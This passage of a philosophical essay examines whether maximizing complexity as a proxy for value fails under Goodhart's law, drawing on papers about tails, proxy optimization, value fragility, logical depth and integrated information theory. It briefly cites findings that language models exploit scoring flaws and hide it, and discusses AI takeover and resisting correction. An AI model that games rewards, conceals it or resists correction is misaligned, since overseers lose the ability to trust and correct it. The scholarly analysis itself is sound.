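"Subexponential" is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. Roughly, it means that if two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly makes up nearly all of it. The power-law example above satisfies the conditions in the first row.

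Kwa and colleagues call that first outcome catastrophic. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post on the same results, objected that ending up where one started is not very bad. The reply was that "catastrophic" alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that no worse result is possible if error and value are independent. The curators would waste all their effort, but the objects they saved would be, on average, no worse than randomly chosen ones.

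Value and score can even be negatively correlated among top scorers. Suppose each score is an object's value plus an error, and the error follows a power law with an exponent of 5. Errors of at least x then exceed x by a third of x on average. If the pass mark is 10, an object worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and the objects of that value that pass score 13 on average. A worthless object needs an error of at least 10, and the worthless objects that pass average about 13.3. The less valuable objects need larger errors to pass, and with this kind of error they also exceed the pass mark by more. A curator who compared only the objects that passed would find that the better ones ranked slightly lower on average.

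The point at which selection becomes counterproductive depends heavily on the distribution of value. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, value has an upper limit and the standard deviation of the error is only 1/256 of that of value. Selection becomes counterproductive once the selector keeps only roughly the top 1 in 256. If value instead follows a power law, as the error does, but with a thinner tail, this happens only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

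### Errors that depend on value

Independence between error and value is a strong assumption, and without it thin tails don't guarantee that high scorers will be valuable. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the value, G, is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for objects whose value lies between −1 and 1, and all other objects have no error. An object needs a value of 10 to score 10 without error, and the probability of that is less than 1 in 10²³. An object with a value of 1 needs an error of 9, which has a probability of about 3 in a million, so nearly all the top scorers are mediocre.

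The paper gives the limit of their average value as 0. It should be 1, because the mediocre objects worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but either way the average stops rising. If every object had errors with a variance of 4, the expected value would be a fifth of the score and would keep rising with it. Removing the errors from the most valuable objects therefore makes selection much less effective. Selecting for complexity would have the same problem if complexity tracked value closely in the best things but only loosely in mediocre ones.

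El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a worst case, in which the average value of the selected objects falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. This happens because the error's tail is thickest for the worst objects. The error still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, so checking its average and variance would not reveal the problem.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes. There is no Goodhart effect if the score stays informative and value rises to its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation between score and value falls to zero among top scorers, but expected value still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, expected value stays below some limit short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

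These definitions differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who count a negative correlation among top scorers as strong. When value is uniform and independent of a power-law error, the result is strong by their definition but only weak by the newer one, because the average value falls to the population average and no further. The archive example with normal errors is benign, even though the curators lose 29% of the available value.

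Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the result is benign if G and X are jointly normal and G has the larger variance, even if the two are correlated. Writing c for their covariance, the expected value of objects that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between M and G. The condition on the variances makes it positive, but any positive correlation between complexity and value would be enough. So if complexity and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, even weakly, selecting for complexity raises expected value at every level.

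Their other case is a single example, not a general theorem. Value is exponentially distributed with a minimum of 0, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where value is smallest. Expected value then falls to 0 as selection becomes stricter, which is the strong form. Surprisingly, it falls faster if the error has a thinner tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reads the earlier results, which it notes are proven only for particular families of distributions, as suggesting that relative tail thickness is the main factor in the outcome. These examples suggest that how error depends on value can matter just as much.

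### Which model fits complexity

Measures of complexity have no maximum. Longer strings can always have longer shortest programs, and for any limit on depth, some strings exceed it. This doesn't establish that the heavy-tail results apply to complexity, because those results depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A normal distribution has no maximum either, and its tails are not heavy.

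Whether complexity has a heavy tail also depends on the scale used to measure it. If depth in computing steps follows a power law, the logarithm of depth has a much thinner, exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that rescaling can sometimes make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed. But taking logarithms doesn't change which object is deepest, so the curators would still save the same one. They need to know whether, among the most complex objects, the more complex ones are also more valuable, and they can't learn that from a measure of complexity alone.

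Treating value as a number on the same scale as complexity is an idealization. Depth is measured in steps, and nobody has a unit of value to add to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a numerical resemblance between a proxy and a goal does not justify relying on the proxy, particularly when the units differ, though it adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. A conversion factor would solve only part of the problem, because someone may be sure that a forest matters more than a dune without being able to say how many times more. If value can only be ranked, "29% of the available value" means nothing, although hundreds of better objects could still have been left behind.

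Even if we grant the scale, nobody has measured how complexity and value vary together. The studies of brains and molecules compared complexity with the presence of consciousness or life, neither of which is an amount of value. Their samples were also far too small to show what happens at the extremes. In the example with power-law errors, selection looks slightly better than with normal errors until the curators keep fewer than one object in ten. With a sample of a hundred objects, they could easily prefer the measure that later fails.

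The assumption that errors are independent of value is also doubtful. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that we should expect independent, additive errors when many small disturbances affect a complex system, but that strong selection is a different situation. Natural selection gives a more specific reason for doubt, because it has produced intricate parasites as well as intricate minds. Much of the complexity that value doesn't explain may therefore belong to harmful things. If the largest errors were concentrated in those things, which no one has shown, selecting for extreme complexity could do worse than choosing at random.

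All these models also assume that the curators choose among existing objects. If people start making objects to get high scores, they may produce kinds that were not among the original million, and the errors found in that million could then be a poor guide to errors in scoring the new objects.

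## Why the link breaks when complexity is maximized

Someone seven feet tall will probably be good at basketball, though not the best player in the league. A scout who signs him for his height gets a slightly worse player than his height suggests, which is regressional Goodhart. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to almost nine feet because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Signing him would have been a different mistake, that of applying a pattern found in ordinary players to a body unlike any of theirs.

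Manheim and Garrabrant call this second mistake extremal Goodhart. It happens when optimization moves into a region where the observed link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Regressional error is the scatter around a pattern within the observed range, so people can measure it by collecting more data from that range. Extremal error comes from extrapolating beyond the range, and data from inside it may not reveal the error.

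### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In model insufficiency, the true relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose an object's value G depends on its complexity M as follows:

G = M − M²/400

Suppose an object's value is C − C²/400, where C is its complexity. Value peaks at 100 when complexity is 200, falls back to zero at 400, and is −125 at 500. If natural objects have a complexity of no more than 10, the second term never subtracts more than 0.25, and anyone with slightly noisy data on them would conclude that value equals complexity.

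In a change of regime, the relation between score and value changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of an instrument that may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and of the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In their simplest model, value differs from the score by one constant below the boundary and by another above it. If value equals the score up to 100 and is 50 less than the score after that, an object that scores 101 is worth only 51. But an object that scores 160 is worth 110, so someone who kept optimizing would end up with more value than the 100 they had at the boundary. A change of regime does lasting harm only if value also stops rising with the score.

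Limits on what can exist can have a similar effect. Suppose that complexity scores and values follow normal distributions with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.75, but that nothing can exist if the squares of its score and its value add up to more than 100. At first, value rises with complexity, averaging about three quarters of the score, until the trend meets the limit at a score of about 8 and a value of about 6. Beyond that, extra complexity leaves less room for value, and an object with the highest possible score, 10, has a value of 0. Nobody would discover this by studying nature, because fewer than one natural object in a quadrillion would score as high as 8.

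### What evolution selected for

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants. Over nearly four billion years, complexity increased where it helped them do so and often disappeared where it didn't, as with the tapeworm's gut. A mutation that made an animal more complex but less fertile would soon have died out. No lineage in nature, therefore, became complex because complexity itself was selected for, so the history of evolution doesn't show what happens when complexity is maximized.

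In a wild flock, a heavy chick is usually a healthy one, because a chick too heavy to run from predators would not live long. Once breeders protected chickens from predators and selected them for fast growth, weight stopped being a reliable sign of health, and many of the birds they produced are so heavy that they have trouble walking.

Human culture adds little evidence. Composers and engineers make complicated things, but usually because they want the music to be good or the machine to work, and even people who design labyrinths want visitors to enjoy them. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people usually learn to approximate complex systems from ones that nobody has optimized. Living things and symphonies are highly optimized, but for other goals, so they are just as poor a guide to what deliberately maximizing complexity would produce.

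Deliberate maximization would also make misleading cases more common. A complexity test for minds works well as long as few mindless objects pass it, but someone who wants high scores can make as many such objects as they like.

### A hundred units of matter

Suppose there are 100 units of matter, and two things can be made from them.

| | Living systems | Purpose-built structure |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity per unit | 1 | 5 |
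| Value per unit | 1 | 0 |

All natural objects are living systems, and their complexity always exactly equals their value. Curators therefore have no error to select by accident, so regressional Goodhart could not arise among natural objects.

If nature uses all the matter, total complexity and total value are both 100. Someone who maximizes complexity will instead turn all the matter into the purpose-built structure, which gives a total complexity of 500 and a total value of 0. This is a change of regime, because the observer's rule was correct for everything nature makes but fails for the purpose-built structure, which nature doesn't make.

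A maximizer will still convert everything if the structure yields only 1.01 points per unit instead of five. It will give up all 100 units of value to raise the score from 100 to 101. Converting a unit always raises the score slightly, however many have already been converted, so the maximizer never has a reason to stop.

A maximizer switches to the purpose-built structure if it is more complex, but the loss depends on how much less valuable it is. If the structure had a value of 0.9 per unit, switching would lose 10 units of value whether the structure yielded 1.01 points of complexity or 5. To conclude that maximizing complexity would be a disaster, we need to know both that some artificial thing could be more complex than a forest and that it would be nearly worthless.

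### Other ways of adding up the score

The example assumes that the score is a simple sum. Suppose it is instead the sum of the square roots of each type's points. With L units left as living systems and P units in the purpose-built structure, the score is

√L + √(5P), where L + P = 100

The score is highest when P = 5L, because moving a little matter from one type to the other would no longer raise it. A maximizer then leaves about 17 units as living systems and uses 83 for the structure. Under this rule, the amount left as living systems depends on the size of the structure's advantage. If the structure yields 1.01 points per unit, the maximizer leaves almost 50 units as living systems.

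Vidal and Delahaye's list of goals includes some other rules. Treating the two types of thing as their components gives the following results.

| Score to maximize | Living units left if the structure yields 5 points | Living units left if it yields 1.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 0 | 0 |
| Points of the more complex type | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 17 | 50 |
| Product of points | 50 | 50 |
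| Points of the less complex type | 83 | 50 |

Logical depth gives some reason to prefer a rule with diminishing returns, since copies add very little to the depth of a whole. A maximizer of total depth would therefore not fill the world with copies of one structure. But how well this protects living systems depends on how many other types of structure there are. If there are ten purpose-built types, each yielding 5 points per unit and each with its own square root in the sum, fewer than 2 units of living systems remain. With a hundred types, about 0.2 units remain.

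The result also depends on what a maximizer can build. If the purpose-built structure needs a rare metal and there is only enough for 30 units, 70 units stay as they are. If the structure needs constant repair by engineers, the engineers and the farms that feed them have to stay too. And if nothing else anyone can make is as complex as a living system, someone who maximizes complexity will fill the world with life. The slow growth law doesn't settle which of these is true, because it limits how quickly depth can grow, not what kind of object it ends up in.

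### Making complexity directly

When the structure yields only 1.01 points per unit, the final score is just 1% higher than nature's. That score is not extreme, yet all the value is gone, because somebody found a way to make complexity without the processes that had linked it to value.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. It happens when someone intervenes on a system instead of selecting among the things already in it. A collector who looks for the most complex objects on Earth will find brains and rainforests, which evolution had to produce first, but a manufacturer with an order for complex objects can make them without evolution.

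Different interventions affect value differently. One kind acts on a shared cause of complexity and value, such as natural selection or learning. Protecting a habitat or opening a school, for example, may increase both. Even then, complexity can become a worse sign of value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but the remaining differences have other causes, so the correlation is likely to fall.

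The link can also break when someone acts on a step between the goal and the proxy. For example, a composer who cares about a string quartet may revise it many times, and the revisions make it more complex. If a patron pays her by the revision, she may keep changing the piece long after the changes have stopped improving it. The quartet will still become more complex, but its complexity will no longer be evidence of how much she cared about the music.

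The most direct way to intervene is to change the proxy itself, as when a teacher alters the grades. The composer could do this by appending a million digits from a long calculation to her score, which would make the piece far deeper but no better.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when people understand how the system works. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone may understand the wind perfectly and still change it by building many windmills in one place. Similarly, a person could know exactly why brains are complex and still build something complex that isn't a brain.

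### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He starts from a 2020 model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which describes a state of the world as a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty in it. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and increasing any feature uses up limited resources. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them.

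Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a process that converges on the highest possible proxy score must drive every feature the proxy omits to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the score. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts would raise the score, so the score can't have been at its maximum.

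This is not yet a proof of harm. In Neth's main example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.6. If the proxy is happiness alone, maximizing it leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 in a world that started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 in a world that started with 2 of each.

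Neth proposes two conditions to separate such cases. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the greatest true value has some feature the proxy omits above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state, but it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which Neth rejects partly because it implies that things can get worse without limit.

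If complexity is the proxy, one omitted feature is the well-being of creatures that can feel. Most people would say that a world without well-being is worse than ours, however complex it is, so for them Actual Balance holds. A pessimist who thinks that suffering outweighs happiness on Earth may disagree, as will anyone who accepts the ambitious ground thesis. The model also assumes that less of a feature always takes fewer resources. This is plausible down to the point where nobody feels anything. But making miserable creatures takes more resources than making none, so the model is no good reason to expect a maximizer of complexity to produce misery.

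Neth also describes a case in which maximizing a proxy is harmless. The limit on resources is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Value and proxy are both highest when all the resources go to y. If y is complexity and x is well-being, this is a version of the modest ground thesis on which a unit of complexity takes the same resources as a unit of well-being and is worth twice as much. Someone who believed this would have no reason to regret a world of pure complexity. A defender of the modest thesis therefore has to say more than that complexity has some final value.

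If the indicator thesis alone is true, complexity may not be one of the features that matter. Neth shows that the theorem still applies to a proxy that is merely correlated with value. But the theorem assumes that a maximizer can lower each feature separately. In the square-root example, 17 units of living systems survive because their complexity comes with value. If someone invented an unfeeling imitation of a forest that was just as complex, took slightly fewer resources to make, and counted as the same type, the maximizer would replace those 17 units as well.

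All these results concern the long run, and they leave open how soon a proxy begins to do harm. Neth therefore considers a cautious strategy, which is to optimize until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in 2022 how much stopping early can matter. The researchers used their proxy to pick the best of many answers that a language model had written. If d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, the true score was close to

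d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive constants. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Regressional error lowers α, but the researchers expect β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. They suggest that longer answers might be better throughout the examples from which the proxy learned, so that it goes on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

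To stop at the peak, someone must notice that true value has begun to fall. This may have become harder with language models, because Chen and colleagues found in a 2025 paper, cited by Neth, that the models exploit flaws in how tasks are scored and hide that they are doing so. Someone using complexity as a proxy for value would need a separate way to recognize value, and the harm would have to appear soon enough to be undone.

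### How fragile is value?

These examples might suggest that pursuing anything slightly different from what matters will destroy what matters. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) calls this idea value fragility, the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them has optimized very hard will be nearly worthless to the other.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith wrote that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. Two sets of values may agree about familiar options because people have compared those options. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down completely. The best option according to one set of values would then be no better than a random option according to the other, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument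 airtight, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

Carlsmith also argues that a well-known remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell doesn't establish fragility. Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, which is bad if we care about one of them. Neth quotes the same remark as the intuition behind his own argument. Carlsmith seems right, because an extreme value of one variable need not ruin everything else. Actual Balance fills part of the gap, but it implies only that the final state is worse than the present one, not that it is nearly worthless.

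Carlsmith gives several kinds of values for which fragility doesn't hold. An agent who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be happy with a future full of them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a world of rocks, and equally content with the purpose-built structure. The usual examples also assume that an agent always wants more resources, but someone who gets 99% of what they want from a single planet has much less reason to take more.

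Fragility may also fail if an optimizer cares a little about what others value. In the resource example, suppose a maximizer adds to the score a bonus of w for each unit of value, so a living unit counts for 1 + w. If the structure yields 1.01 points per unit, a bonus of just over 0.01 saves all the living systems. If it yields 5 points, the bonus has to exceed 4 to save any of them. A little concern for others goes further when the optimizer's own wants are easy to satisfy, which is the case Carlsmith emphasizes.

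Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much. People's values differ slightly too, so if every small difference made an optimized future worthless, almost everyone would find almost everyone else's ideal future worthless. But he expects that many of these futures would seem pretty good to him. If so, some differences in values are tolerable even under extreme optimization, and we have to ask which ones.

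In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that an agent who optimizes the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong values would leave a world with roughly no value. But he denies that an AI's motives must be exactly right for it to be safe, because an AI could refuse to seize power or to resist correction, whatever future it prefers. Likewise, someone who wants the most complex future possible but will not kill or steal to get it is much less dangerous than someone who will do anything for it.

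Carlsmith points out that the standard example of a paperclip maximizer involves values very different from ours, so even a mild pursuit of paperclips produces little that people want. It is harder to tell how much valuing complexity differs from our values. A conservationist with enough money to save one of two habitats will often choose the same one whether she cares about complexity or about the animals. If she could turn the land into anything, her choice might depend entirely on which she cared about.

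## What the highest-scoring objects would be

In the example with 100 units of matter, the purpose-built structure was more complex than a forest and worth nothing. Whether anything like it could exist depends on how we measure complexity. Defenders of organized complexity already reject raw Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random noise. They prefer logical depth, so logical depth is a fairer test.

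### A deep string that nobody reads

Bennett wanted depth to pick out objects that could only have come from a long history, such as a genome, but his definition doesn't require that history to involve life or thought. An engineer could write a 1,000-bit program that starts with a simple pattern of a million cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and repeatedly updates every cell by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. After a year, the program prints the cells and stops. If there is no much quicker way to reach the final pattern, those million bits are very deep, even though they may look random and nobody needs them.

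A deep string has to be long. A single 1 is not deep, even if some program runs for a year before printing it, because "print 1" produces it immediately. Any string has a fast program that contains it, so a string can be deep only if that program is much longer than the shortest one. The engineer's pattern meets this condition, because a program that contains it needs about a million bits, while the shortest needs about a thousand.

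Years of work can produce a string that fails the condition. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that required squaring a number almost 80 trillion times, dividing each result by a fixed 616-digit number and carrying only the remainder forward. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished the calculation in 2019 after about three and a half years. A program that repeats the calculation has to contain the fixed number, and Fabrot's answer is no longer than that number. The program is therefore no shorter than one that simply prints the answer, so the answer is almost certainly shallow.

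The engineer would also struggle to prove that her pattern is deep, and the great depth of practical examples is usually a conjecture. The direct method is to run every program of up to slightly more than 1,000 bits and check that none prints the pattern quickly, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ such programs. She might even have chosen a rule that has a shortcut. If each cell just adds up its neighbours and keeps the remainder after division by two, a computer can use algebra to skip most of the steps.

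Vidal and Delahaye would presumably accept that the pattern has value if it is deep, as they do for other lifeless objects. This is consistent and doesn't commit them to ranking the pattern above a forest.

They could add that a forest is probably much deeper. The fastest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, or a few times 10²⁵ a year. About 10³⁰ single-celled organisms are alive today, and life has existed for about 10¹⁷ seconds. If the number of cells had been similar for most of that time, a simulation that used one step per second for each cell would take about 10⁴⁷ steps. Nobody knows how much of that history the shortest program for a forest would have to repeat, but even a billionth of those steps would be far more than any existing computer could perform. So someone who wanted to maximize depth today might do best to protect forests.

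Zenil thinks uncomputability is an advantage in a general ethical framework because it gives people an open-ended direction instead of a fixed goal. But because nobody can calculate depth, people would have to rely on estimates, such as the running time of the shortest program they had found. They could cheat by raising these estimates, which can be easier than raising depth itself. Rivest could solve his own puzzle quickly because he knew the factors of the 616-digit number. A manufacturer with a similar secret could sell strings that seemed to have taken years to compute.

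### The Bitcoin blockchain

Vidal and Delahaye give a real example of a deep record with no obvious beauty, the Bitcoin blockchain. Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank, and its blockchain is a public list of payments, divided into blocks and stored on thousands of computers. To add a block, computers called miners look for a number that, when run through a hash function with the rest of the block's header, gives a result below a set target. The only known method is trial and error. In 2025 each block took more than 10²³ tries across the network, but anyone can check a winning number almost instantly.

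This record is probably deep. A program that prints it quickly has to contain the winning numbers in full, whereas a slow program can leave out part of each number and search for it again. This saves about 75 bits for each recent block, so over many thousands of blocks the fast program ends up millions of bits longer than the slow one. The argument assumes that nobody finds a shortcut through the hash function.

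Vidal and Delahaye go further and say that the blockchain connects depth "in practice" with intrinsic value, because its depth makes the record almost impossible to falsify. To change an old payment, a thief would have to redo the search for the block containing it and for every later block, and overtake the honest miners while they kept adding more. But people want a record that is hard to falsify because they want to know who owns what. The blockchain's security therefore has instrumental value, and depth helps produce that security.

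Users can also have security without so much depth. Until September 2022, Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, relied on miners who competed by trial and error, as Bitcoin's do. It then switched to a system in which people who add blocks put down deposits, which they can lose if they cheat. The newer blocks record no long search, but people still trust them with large sums.

Equal depth doesn't guarantee equal worth to users either. When a group of users split from Bitcoin in August 2017 to create Bitcoin Cash, they kept the whole blockchain up to that point. The two records were equally deep at the split, but the new coin traded for far less than the old one. Vidal and Delahaye can dismiss the difference because they hold that market value generally doesn't follow organized complexity, but then they can't use bitcoin's price as evidence that the blockchain has final value.

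Miners have to search just as long to add an empty block as a full one. A chain of empty blocks could therefore hold as much of this computation as the real one without recording any purchases. Few users would see a reason to keep it. Mining seems to matter because of what it protects, as a library's security system does.

### Phi and the conscious grid

Consciousness researchers have faced a similar problem since 2014. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which inspired the brain test PCI, assigns physical systems a number called phi (Φ) that is meant to measure how much consciousness they have. Critics found that very simple systems could get enormous scores. The case is only an analogy, because phi does not measure value.

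Phi measures how much information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. To calculate the version that critics discussed in 2014, divide the system into two parts, A and B. Set A's inputs at random while holding B's fixed, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system's phi is the total effective information (EI) that flows in both directions between two parts of the system. Phi uses the division across which least information flows, after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts. The sensor in a digital camera has millions of light detectors, but they don't affect one another, so cutting the sensor in two would lose nothing, and its phi is zero.

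In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that only evaluates a polynomial. It takes a list of numbers as the coefficients and calculates the polynomial's value at equally many points. Every output depends on every input, which makes such calculations useful for correcting errors when DVD players read scratched discs. In a slightly altered version of the system, phi is half of the information the system can hold. Aaronson argued that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, which existing computers could handle, its phi would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

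Aaronson had to make the system less integrated before the definition gave it a very high phi. In the original version, all divisions were equally weak after the adjustment for size, so phi had no single value. He replaced half of the outputs with copies of the other half, which left one weakest division.

Aaronson argued that a machine can score highly without connecting every part to every other part, which would be difficult in a real machine. In an expander graph, each logic gate may have only three wires, yet every group of gates up to a certain size connects to a larger group, so information spreads through the whole network. The gates can be as simple as XOR gates, which switch on when an odd number of their inputs are on. Aaronson was certain that such a network is not conscious, though he wrote that the brain might also be an expander.

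He accepted that phi could be a decent rule of thumb for finding the parts of the brain involved in consciousness, and that a high phi might be necessary for consciousness, but he denied that it is sufficient. Someone who accepts the indicator thesis about complexity and value but rejects the ground thesis takes a similar position.

### Tononi's reply

Tononi answered with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander made of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a plain square grid of them would be too. Aaronson estimates that the phi of a square grid is about the square root of the number of gates, so a grid of a trillion gates would score about a million.

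Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test of a theory, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He thought a theory of consciousness should explain established facts about the brain. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. His theory can explain this by the small number of connections between the cerebellum's modules.

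Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. Someone staring at a blank wall is aware of countless locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near to or far from them. He thought that some physical mechanism must produce all these relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so even when its gates are off.

Aaronson replied that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. He also thought that Tononi used common sense selectively. No experiment can rule out that the cerebellum has a separate consciousness, so anyone who treats its lack of consciousness as a fact should be willing to say the same of a grid. Aaronson compared a theory that calls the grid conscious to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice, which we would conclude was wrong.

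### Rings of forty units

Tononi and his colleagues have since changed the definition of phi. In the current version, one quantity determines which sets of units are conscious wholes, and a set qualifies only if it scores higher than every other set that overlaps it. Phi then adds up the contributions of the set's parts and of the relations between them. Phi can be very sensitive to wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows two six-unit networks, one with a phi of 0.48 and the other 11,452.

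Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that phi can be enormous in a much plainer system. His units form a ring, and each switches on if an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If the ring has at least eight units and the number is not divisible by three, the whole ring is more integrated than any part of it, so it qualifies as a conscious whole. When all N units are on, phi is at least

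2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A computer program checked every step of the proof.

| Units in the ring | Phi is at least |
|---|---|
| 13 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 27 million |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ |

Phi grows so fast because every stretch of three or more neighbouring units and the relations among overlapping stretches contribute to it. Each additional stretch doubles the number of possible combinations.

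With all its units on, the ring never changes, because each unit has three inputs on, an odd number, and so stays on. A very short program can describe the ring and quickly print its state, so the ring also has almost no logical depth. In 2014 Aaronson teased Tononi that a grid pasted to a wall would be conscious while a row of gates strung along a rope would not, because a row had a tiny phi under the older definition. Mayeux's ring is a row with its ends joined, and its phi is enormous under the newer definition. Mayeux takes no position on whether it is conscious.

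Nobody has calculated phi for a brain, so the proof doesn't show that a ring of forty units scores higher than one. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that phi is not well defined for real brains. The formula requires a system's next state to depend only on its present state, but in the models scientists usually use, a brain's next state also depends on earlier ones. Researchers have calculated phi only for toy systems. They can measure PCI in patients, but it is a proxy for phi and not an approximation to it, since no one can say how far apart the two might be. If a brain does have a phi, it could be far greater than 10⁴⁶. But phi has no upper limit for rings, so for any finite score, some ring scores higher.

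Barrett and colleagues also offer a different defence from Tononi's. They accept that a grid of inactive gates can have an unlimited phi, but deny that it would have a rich conscious life. On their reading of the theory, the grid would experience an empty space that never changed. They suggest replacing the single score with several, such as average phi, how much the contents of experience vary over time, and how complex the experience is. An inactive grid would score well only on average phi.

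The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, distinguishes the theory's claim that phi measures integrated information from its claim that conscious systems are those that have integrated information. If phi is a bad measure, the second claim may still be true despite the counterexamples. Similarly, someone who values organized complexity can say that a deep but pointless string is an objection to logical depth as a measure, not to the value of complexity. They then need a better measure, or at least a reason to exclude the string other than that it seems worthless.

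Accepting the surprising result is also reasonable if the theory has enough in its favour. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, notes that integrated information theory offers a simple and elegant link between consciousness and the physical world, a link that philosophers of very different views need. Vidal and Delahaye can make a similar case for depth, which would replace a long list of values with one. But they have less independent evidence, because researchers could check PCI against people's reports, and no comparable test exists for value.

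Barrett and colleagues doubt that integrated information theory can capture the capacity for suffering, so we could not use a high phi to judge whether a system's experiences were good.

### Bostrom's society without anyone in it

Not every troubling case results from a bad formula. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future economy in which digital minds do the work. Firms copy the most productive minds, and competition rewards anything that lowers costs. The workers might start as complete simulations of human brains, then hand over more and more of their tasks to cheaper, specialized programs until nothing like a human mind was left.

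As an extreme case, Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland without children".

The firms in this story are only trying to cut costs, not to maximize complexity. The society is still a good test of complexity as a value, since it would be complex on any reasonable measure. It has a long history. Its many different parts work together, so Nozick would have to grant it a high degree of organic unity. It might also be better than we are at preserving and adding to its own complexity, as Vidal and Delahaye's imperatives require. In nature, a society like that would be full of creatures whose lives could go well or badly, and Bostrom removes only those creatures.

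Some philosophers think that a machine with goals could have interests even if it felt nothing, and that achieving its goals would make its life go better. Bostrom's society has no conscious beings and no beings with morally important interests of this kind. If it has any final value, that value must therefore come from something other than anyone's welfare.

Whether such a society is possible depends on what produces consciousness. Functionalists hold that anything with the right functional organization is conscious, whatever it is made of. They would expect at least the simulated brains to be conscious, though not necessarily the specialized programs that replaced them. Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that a digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. On their view, a society running entirely on ordinary computers would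 closely match Bostrom's description, even if its members spoke and acted like us.

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, go further and doubt that a universe without consciousness would genuinely exist, since it would not exist for anyone. They quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared such a world to "a play before empty benches". On their view the loss would be total, but few people need such a strong claim to be troubled by Bostrom's society, because they can agree that it exists and still ask what is good about it.

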